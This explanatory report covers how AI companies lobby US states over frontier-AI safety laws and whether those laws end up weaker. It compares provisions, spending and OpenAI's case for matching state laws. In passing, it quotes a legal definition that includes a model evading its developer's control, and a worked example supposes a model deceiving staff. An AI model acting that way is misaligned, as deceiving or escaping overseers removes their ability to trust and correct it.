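# How AI companies lobby states on frontier-AI safety laws, and whether the laws end up weaker

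## What state frontier-AI laws do, and what it means to call one weak

Frontier-AI safety laws put duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent disasters such as a biological attack or large cyberattack carried out with a model's help. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, but Congress has not. The companies they cover have tried to shape these laws. OpenAI wants the large states to pass matching laws, Anthropic wants each new state to go further than the last, and trade groups and investors have opposed many of the bills outright. People disagree about whether this pressure has weakened the laws, partly because they measure weakness against different things.

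### Why the states make these rules

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Senators led by Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, spent weeks revising it to fit Senate rules, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, and President Trump signed the rest into law three days later.

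The vote left states free to regulate frontier models, though it was not about those models. Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, her examples of what states should be free to do were fighting robocalls and deepfakes and making rules for safe autonomous vehicles.

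Congress has not filled the gap since. Over the following year, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, late November 2026). Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia argued at a panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

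The main state laws and bills, in order of date, are these:

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047. The bill would have put duties on model developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
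- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which the legislature had passed in June. An amending law follows in March 2026.
- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signs SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.
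- July 2026: The Massachusetts Senate passes frontier-AI rules inside a large economic development bill. In mid-November negotiators for the two chambers were still working on a final version.

### The terms the laws share

Most of these measures use the same few definitions, with small differences in wording. The versions below come from SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

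A foundation model is trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It is a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

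Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

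All the enacted laws centre on the safety framework, a document that the developer writes and publishes on how it assesses and limits these risks. California's SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework" and requires it to cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from models the company uses only internally.

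### How a bill becomes law, and where it can change

A state bill usually goes through committees and a floor vote in one chamber, then through the same steps in the other, and then to the governor. Legislators can amend it at nearly every stage.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the state Senate passed it on 28 May, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Its official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a duity to undergo annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. After more Assembly amendments on 5 September, the committee warned in a further analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September,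 without the audit duty. The Senate then had to vote on the Assembly's changes and approved them by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

In other states, a bill can change at further points. In New York, the governor can make her signature conditional on a chapter amendment, a set of changes that she and the legislature agree on in advance and later enact as a separate bill. So the version both chambers passed in June 2025 is not the law that now binds companies. In Massachusetts, a six-member conference committee reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill. The committees have until 5 January 2027 to finish, and a State House reporter quoted in NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) said that nobody had much sense of where the negotiations stood. If a clause is removed at this stage, there may be little public record of who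 wanted it removed.

### Six features that make a law strong or weak

The first feature is coverage. SB 1047 would have covered companies that only rent out computing power, and some models that a company had fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. SB 53 covers only developers above the compute threshold. CSIS reports that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen in the band below. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so the true number above the threshold may well be higher, and outsiders often cannot tell which models a law covers.

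A law can also require a company only to publish what it does, or to meet a standard that someone else has set. SB 53 falls between the two. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so breaking a commitment in the framework breaks the law. But the company chooses those commitments. It must describe how it "approaches" each subject, and the statute does not define how much risk is too much. The company can later loosen its framework without anyone's permission, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

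A law's strength also depends on whether it lets anyone stop a release. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such provision in the newer California, New York, Illinois or Michigan bills. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, but it does not have to wait for an official to read the report. A company could still commit in its framework not to release a model above some threshold, and the state could then fine it for breaking that commitment.

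Laws can require two kinds of verification. A compliance audit checks whether the developer follows its own framework and makes the disclosures the law requires, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. An independent risk evaluation assesses how dangerous the model is, regardless of what the framework says. SB 53 requires neither, only a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved. Illinois requires the audit. The Massachusetts Senate adopted an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that would require an annual audit and an independent evaluation at least every 120 days.

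Penalties matter both for their size and for who can seek them. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that could count as a large frontier developer, with about $500 million in annual revenue, one maximum fine is about 0.2% of that revenue, though fines for several violations would add up. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to meet their duties under SB 53, such as reporting serious incidents.

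The last feature is civil liability, meaning whether people harmed by a model can sue the developer. A law can create a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach of the statute itself. It can create a liability shield, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Or it can leave the existing law of negligence and product defects alone, as SB 53 mostly does. SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but it gives the public no new right to sue over a bad framework and states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. Civil liability can outweigh the other five features, because a law with demanding audits and a broad shield might leave injured people worse off than no law would.

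### Weaker than what?

Even once the features are settled, calling a law "weaker" requires a point of comparison. People use at least four, and the same law can be weaker by one but not by another.

A law can be called weak compared with an earlier draft, which is the easiest comparison to check because both versions are written down. SB 53 is weaker than its July 2025 draft, which included the audit duty. It is no weaker on that point than the bill as first introduced, which according to CSIS did not require outside evaluators either. But an earlier version counted incidents with at least 100 deaths as catastrophic, and the final one lowered the number to 50, so the law covers more incidents. Legislators also sometimes include a clause they expect to trade away, so the loss of a clause does not show that lobbying removed it or that it ever had the votes.

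A law can be called weak in comparison with another state's law. New York's final RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, so California's law is weaker on this point. (Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.) But CSIS notes that SB 53 has detailed whistleblower protections and the final RAISE Act has none, so neither law is stronger on every point. People can also mistake which provision is stricter. CCIA, a technology trade group, called the severity threshold in the original New York bill "more stringent" than SB 53's because it required 100 casualties rather than 50, but a higher threshold is more lenient towards developers because it leaves more incidents outside the law.

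SB 53 looks considerably better when compared with what would otherwise have passed. A year earlier, the California legislature had passed a stricter bill, but Newsom vetoed it and the state was left with no frontier law. There was no federal one either. If SB 53 had failed too, developers would likely have continued with voluntary measures. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the main gain for them was that the attorney general could now enforce their promises. Some duties went further than existing practice. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in July 2025 that SB 53 would make companies assess the risks of models they use only internally and publish the results, which no major developer was doing. The signed law requires only a confidential summary of any such assessment, sent to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another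 reasonable schedule that the company chooses. This duty is weaker than the one in the draft, but it is still more than companies would likely have faced without SB 53.

Measuring the effect of lobbying requires comparing the law that passed with the one that would have passed if the companies had stayed silent, which nobody can observe. In California, that might have been SB 53 with its audit clause intact. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is only a rough guide to what he would have signed, since one of his stated objections was that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and SB 53 has the same focus. The Illinois law shows that an audit duty can get through a legislature with some industry support. But Illinois acted a year later, after two other states had acted, so its law is weak evidence about what could have passed in California in 2025.

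Safety advocates care most about how a law compares with **what the risk requires**, which depends on a judgment about the danger that legal texts cannot settle. CSIS calls the measures that most jurisdictions agree on a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, which found that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. People who think the danger is small or speculative consider the same law excessive. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), called SB 53 "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and doubted that it would improve safety enough to justify the burden. The California legislature did not claim that the law was sufficient. Its findings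 in SB 53 describe the aim as more transparency and add that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the statute does not impose a general duty to take that care.

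## How AI companies influence state bills

While a bill is pending, companies can influence it through lobbyists, comments on drafts, endorsements and talks with the governor. They can also spend on elections, which affects who votes on later bills and how willing those legislators are to oppose the industry. The election spending is much larger, but California and New York had enacted their laws before the groups behind it spent most of their money.

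### Lobbying in the state capitals

Companies that lobby state officials have to report what they spend. The clearest figures are for California, where CalMatters, in *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), gave these totals for 2025:

| Company | Spending on lobbying California officials, 2025 | Comparison with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | at least $4.6 million | its highest since it began in 2010 |
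| Google | more than $3.5 million | $10 million in 2024 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $300,000 | its highest so far |
| Anthropic | more than $200,000 | the first year it reported any |
| OpenAI | more than $155,000 | nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year |

These totals cover much more than frontier-safety bills. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, also has stakes in cryptocurrency companies. Google's $10 million in 2024 went towards defeating both AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash* (San Jose Inside, August 2026) counts Anthropic among the companies spending money in Sacramento to stop or soften seven bills on data centres.

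The spending totals are also a poor guide to influence. OpenAI spent about one-thirtieth as much as Meta, but Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a May 2026 interview with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, described the California and New York laws as largely reflecting OpenAI's preferred policies, after substantial input from its lobbyists. California passed SB 53 even though Meta, which campaigns openly against AI regulation, spent the most that year.

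Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Both chambers had passed the RAISE Act the month before, so the main remaining decisions were the governor's. No comparable tally of company lobbying spending in Illinois appears to be public.

The same companies spend far more on lobbying in Washington. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about ten times what it reported in Sacramento for all of 2025.

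### Drafts and endorsements

Companies can often comment on a bill before the public sees it. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, said he gave the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second one that December, before he introduced the bill. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he described some replies as very substantive. He said other groups offered no edits and later spent money trying to kill the bill, singling out venture capital groups in California.

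Sponsors have good reason to share drafts with companies, which can spot technical mistakes in a definition. But this makes lobbying harder to measure. If a company persuades a sponsor to drop a clause before the bill is introduced, the first public version already lacks it, and comparing public versions will show no weakening. Testimony at committee hearings is public, but it comes after the bill is introduced.

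A leading developer can also offer or withhold its endorsement to seek changes to a bill. An endorsement helps the bill's sponsor answer the claim that it would drive the industry away. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which included mandatory third-party audits. Politico did not report any concession to OpenAI in return. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. He called its earlier state lobbying "reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

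OpenAI has asked California to toughen a state law it once fought, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). So not every request from a company is an attempt to weaken a bill.

### The subpoenas to Encode

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and Calvin. Politico linked Calvin's subpoena to his work on SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different reason in posts on X that October. He said OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk and wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring.

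The lawsuit gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about funding. But Calvin said the subpoena also demanded his private messages with California legislators, which OpenAI would not obviously need for that purpose. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small organisation has to spend time and money on legal help to respond to a subpoena. The subpoena did not stop SB 53 from becoming law.

### Governors

Lehane told Politico that OpenAI had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors, whom he called "incredibly important". He said many bills move through the legislature, but the final decision tends to rest with the governor's office. He added that Newsom and Hochul were especially sensitive to how an overly strict law could hurt their states' chances of profiting from AI.

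Calvin gave a similar account, saying that OpenAI had watered down New York's bill largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos denied that any one stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office did not respond. Lehane and Calvin disagree about most else, so their agreement is good evidence that OpenAI worked through the governors. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused any particular change, because Lehane benefits from a reputation for getting results and Calvin has an interest in showing that OpenAI weakened the laws.

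California officials can also ask companies to donate to nonprofits, which the state calls behested payments. CalMatters found that Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of officials including Newsom and legislators from both parties. Google made one, of $10,000, at Scott Wiener's request in June 2025, while his SB 53 was before the Assembly. A Newsom spokesperson said these donations do not influence state decisions. Critics say the payments build relationships, which is plausible, but nobody has linked one to a change in a frontier-AI bill.

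### Trade groups

Trade groups let companies oppose a bill without doing so in their own names. The Chamber of Progress and NetChoice both called on Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, which the Chamber of Progress told her "lacks a clear policy rationale". New York's technology companies also have their own association, Tech:NYC. Because a trade group represents its members as a whole, it can oppose a bill that one of them supports. Its letters are therefore weak evidence of what any single company wants, even though member companies help pay for the letters.

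The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, ran the best-documented campaign in Albany. According to Transformer, the group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic reported spending in Sacramento that year. One contract covered online petitions, community outreach and recruiting local people. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads against the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times, and some of its Facebook ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said he had not seen lobbying this intense since his social media bill two years earlier.

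### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

The largest sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money to candidates. Andreessen Horowitz launched the best-known network, Leading the Future, in August 2025. The network favors a single federal framework in place of state AI laws. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

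The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have stressed that they are independent of the political groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), though OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. The separation matters because OpenAI asks large states to pass matching laws, while its president has funded a group that wants Congress to override state laws. OpenAI's staff evidently did not see Brockman's donations as purely private. He had planned to give another $25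 million but backed out after employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Leading the Future's main target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network entered the race in November 2025, and *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported its first advertisement against him on 10 December. Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month. Later advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analytics company, and for past support from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive.

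The campaign drew even more money to Bores's side. Most of it came from Public First, a network that two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up to back candidates who want to regulate AI. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* contains a breakdown by group:

- Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores.
- Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First, spent more than $13 million for him.
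- You Can Push Back, which the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen funds, spent $3.3 million for him.
- DREAM NYC, with donors who include AI workers, spent $2.5 million for him.

The total is more than $27 million. Counting only the two main networks gives $23 million, based on NDTV Profit's later figures of $8 million and $15 million. Employees of AI companies also gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 directly.

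Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. The result is hard to credit to the AI industry, since Bores had more than twice as much AI-linked money behind him as against him. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million in backing from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him nationally known. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies.

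Anthropic's part in the race is less clear than many reports suggest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) says Anthropic funds Jobs and Democracy PAC. But Transformer calls that funding indirect and reports that Public First cannot use Anthropic's donations to influence elections. If so, other donors must have paid for the advertisements supporting Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also funded Public First.

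### Meta and Google in California's state races

The Bores race was for a seat in Congress, so its effect on state law could only be indirect. Meta and Google have also spent money on the people who will vote on California's bills. In 2025 Meta gave $20 million to its own California super PAC and $45 million to another that can work in several states (Freeman, 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). Unlike the Brockmans' donations, this was company money. Meta openly explained its purpose, telling Fox Business that Sacramento's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation" (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*).

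Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to a separate committee, California Leads. Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Newsom, helps run it. The committee says its funders do not choose candidates or shape its strategy, according to the Politico report *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026).

By May 2026, committees backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten state Assembly and Senate races. By November, California Leads had spent $17 million and Meta's own California committee $2.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026).

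In one Assembly primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million in under two months to attack labour leader Ada Briceño and promote her fellow Democrat Mark Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño had led Pulido in her own campaign's polling, and she blamed the spending for her defeat. Pulido is one of at least nine Democrats with business backing who won seats in the legislature. However, California Leads supported some Republicans who lost, including a sitting state senator.

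Reporter Kate Wolffe pointed out in KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026) that eight of the nine have never served in the legislature, so nobody knows how they will vote. Some of them have promised to put guardrails on AI. The donors' interests were also mixed. Larsen helped fund both the campaign for Bores and Grow California, a committee that spent $24 million on moderate Democrats. He supported AI regulation in one race but opposed a candidate in another who wanted moratoriums on anything related to AI.

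### How the money fared in 2026

| Group | Known funders | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won seats in Congress; two races undecided in early November |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and others | more than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won seats in Congress |
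| California Leads | mostly Meta and Google | $17 million | many winners among its Democrats; several Republicans lost |
| Meta's California committee | Meta | $2.6 million | at least three of the five candidates it backed won |

The first two rows come from NDTV Profit and the California results from the Los Angeles Times. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not mean that its spending was more effective. The candidates it backed in riskier races did badly. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a seat that Republicans had expected to hold, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

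Winning candidates also do not always support their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

The campaign against Bores may still have affected state laws by frightening other legislators. Leading the Future appeared to be copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, partly as a warning to others. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators worry about how much money an industry has to spend, even if nobody has yet spent any against them. This effect would be hard to detect because legislators rarely announce the bills they decided not to introduce. But any such fear did not stop Illinois from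 enacting its audit requirement about a month after Bores lost.

### What disclosure rules leave out

Lobbying reports show how much a company spent, but usually not what it asked for. California's totals don't show whether Anthropic's lobbyists spent a given month supporting an audit clause or opposing a data-centre bill. Comments on unpublished drafts and private conversations with a governor's staff often leave no public record. This gap matters especially for New York's chapter amendment.

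Trade groups make it harder to see who pays for lobbying. New York's records link the lobbying contracts to the American Innovators Network, but they do not show how much of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz. The group also advertised on X, which does not publish what advertisers spend.

Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits that work alongside them often do not have to. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state-level AI rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*. The Anthropic-linked network, which campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, has also received millions of dollars from donors whose names are not public, the Los Angeles Times reported. The public therefore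 cannot fully trace the money on either side.

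## OpenAI's case for matching laws in the large states

OpenAI wants large states to pass matching frontier-safety laws, a strategy that Lehane calls reverse federalism. The company first asked the federal government to stop states from making such laws. Between March 2025 and September 2026, it gradually accepted more state regulation, though it still wanted some limits on what states do.

### From preemption to reverse federalism

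In March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed an exchange (Lehane, 2025). Companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis to keep it informed about risks and capabilities. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. OpenAI cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such rules, and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

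OpenAI mainly argued that a patchwork of state laws could slow companies down, and that it would help China catch up because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. But the proposal contained no binding federal safety rules to replace the state ones. If Congress had agreed to it, participating developers would have faced few mandatory frontier-safety rules from either level of government.

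In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California Assembly, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to "harmonise" state rules with national and global ones. OpenAI (2025) summarised the letter as asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. OpenAI had already signed the code and committed to working with CAISI, so it could probably have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

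California and New York adopted a narrower version of this idea. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) explain that New York can designate a federal rule or standard as equivalent to its own, a provision that draws on SB 53. Companies can then comply with the state requirement by meeting the federal one. The state decides what counts as equivalent, so a company cannot qualify just by signing an agreement of its choice.

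Lehane described the new strategy to Politico in May 2026, when both states had enacted their laws and Congress was deadlocked. He wanted the big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice, much as the technology industry had done with state privacy laws. He said he still preferred a federal law, but he thought California, New York and Illinois would regulate anyway and the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass.

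The following month, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out the strategy's final step, in which Congress would use the three state laws as a foundation, add federal testing of the most capable models, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. OpenAI had also asked for preemption in 2025, but now it did so in exchange for mandatory federal rules. Its general policy agenda, published a day later, also supports preemption once a comprehensive federal framework is in place (OpenAI, 2026).

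### What OpenAI wants every state to require

In July 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, named three elements that state laws should share:

- a documented safety framework with risk assessments for frontier models, and public disclosure of the assessments and their results
- reporting of serious safety incidents
- independent, objective audits.

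Lehane wrote that California, New York and Illinois had aligned on these elements, but only the Illinois law requires audits. OpenAI's list is therefore stricter than two of the three laws the company presents as models. Read literally, the list implies that California and New York should also require audits, though Lehane did not say so outright.

He also warned against "policy creep", where extra provisions make state laws diverge, and "mission creep", where states take on work that belongs to the federal government. In his view, states should not manage significant national security risks or make national security decisions for the whole country. He also said they should not conduct highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems.

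This is a good argument against states running the tests themselves. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists, and sometimes secret information, that a state agency is unlikely to have. But a state could require developers to hire an independent evaluator even if it had no such specialists, just as a government can require financial audits without doing the audits itself.

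In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to require periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified, so it does not oppose independent evaluation in general. But Congress has not passed such a requirement, and if states don't either, developers will have no legal duty to get an independent assessment.

OpenAI relaxed this position somewhat on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. OpenAI said it still preferred a federal requirement for such assessments, but that California could help establish the system while Congress had not acted. The other three covered standards for AI auditors, protections for young people who use companion chatbots,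 and screening of gene-synthesis orders. Lehane added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

### How a few states can set a national rule

The mechanism depends first on the compute and revenue thresholds, which place the heaviest duties on only a handful of developers. These companies sell the same models across the country. Withdrawing from California, New York and Illinois to avoid their laws would be very expensive, because the three states together hold about a fifth of the US population.

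A developer can also reuse much of its paperwork across states. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, says the California and New York laws mandate identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A company can write one framework for both states, and it must publish that framework, so people in states with no frontier law can read it too.

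Later legislatures copy text from earlier laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York's final law copies much of SB 53, including most of its legislative findings and many of its key definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. Copying saves drafting time, and a sponsor can point out that another governor has already signed the same text.

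The last step is for Congress to adopt what the large states' laws share. Lehane argues that building on these laws should make a single national regime easier to establish because the states are large and influential. This is the least tested part of the strategy, since Congress never passed a federal law on privacy, the precedent Lehane cites. But even if Congress never passes one on frontier AI, the first three steps could still produce something close to a national standard, as long as the large states keep their laws aligned.

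### A worked example with incident deadlines

The state laws do differ on how quickly a developer must report a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models has been deceiving staff in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is in immediate danger. All three laws will be in force by then, and the company would face these deadlines:

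| State | Usual deadline | Report due in this example | Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | 24 hours |
| New York | 72 hours | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | 24 hours |

The company could report to New York and Illinois on Thursday and wait another 12 days to tell California, but it would gain little from the delay. By Thursday it would already have established the main facts, written a report and told two state governments. A single process for all three states would have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

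Alston & Bird, a law firm, describes New York's reporting duty as significantly stricter than California's, partly because California's covers only incidents that the developer definitely knows have occurred. A company with a single reporting process would therefore need to start it at the earliest point any of the laws requires, as well as meet the shortest deadline.

New York's shorter deadline doesn't change California's law. A developer that reports to California on day ten has met the deadline there, and California's attorney general cannot fine it for being slower than New York requires. California gets the report sooner only if the company chooses to send it to every state at once.

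If a fourth large state set a 48-hour deadline, the company would have to speed up its single process again, and the report would be due on Wednesday. If Illinois had instead copied California's 15 days, the company would have gained almost nothing, because New York's 72 hours would still apply. People who want faster reporting need to persuade only one state, so a company that wants more time has to persuade every large state. A company seeking uniform rules therefore has to care about each large state, even when the others have already passed laws it likes.

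An audit requirement in one state can affect other states in the same way. Only Illinois requires audits, but the auditor will examine a safety framework that the developer also uses for models it sells elsewhere. From 2028, the developer must have an audit every year and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to an overview of the law by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments. Californians will therefore be able to read the results even though California has not passed an audit law.

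The mechanism does not work for every kind of rule. A large fine in one state does not increase the fines in another, and a right to sue under one state's law does not automatically extend to people elsewhere. States could also make demands that no single process can meet. If two states required audits under incompatible standards, the developer would need two audits, which is why OpenAI asks in its blueprint for common standards that would let an audit count in more than one jurisdiction.

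### What differing laws really cost

OpenAI argues for uniformity partly by citing the number of state AI bills, which it counted at 781 in March 2025 and about 1,000 by August. But most bills never become law, and many AI laws don't apply to frontier developers. *The Patchwork Myth*, a Commonplace magazine article arguing that the urgency of federal preemption is overstated, reports that 136 of the 1,136 bills proposed in 2025 became law, and that only 26 of those regulated private companies' use or development of AI.

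Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, after New York had aligned its law with California's, Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that frontier developers were not yet facing the substantial extra compliance burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. This undercuts the claim that a costly patchwork of conflicting state rules already exists. But it also partly supports OpenAI's strategy, since the two states' matching laws kept the burden low. The finding doesn't show what compliance would cost if ten states each wrote their own rules.

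That burden would depend on how the rules differed. Different reporting deadlines are easy to handle, as the example shows, because a company can follow the shortest. Conflicting definitions would be harder, and several state reviews of the same unreleased model could be harder still if each had its own evaluators, methods and timetable. OpenAI's concern about duplicated technical reviews therefore seems much better founded than its general warning about the number of bills.

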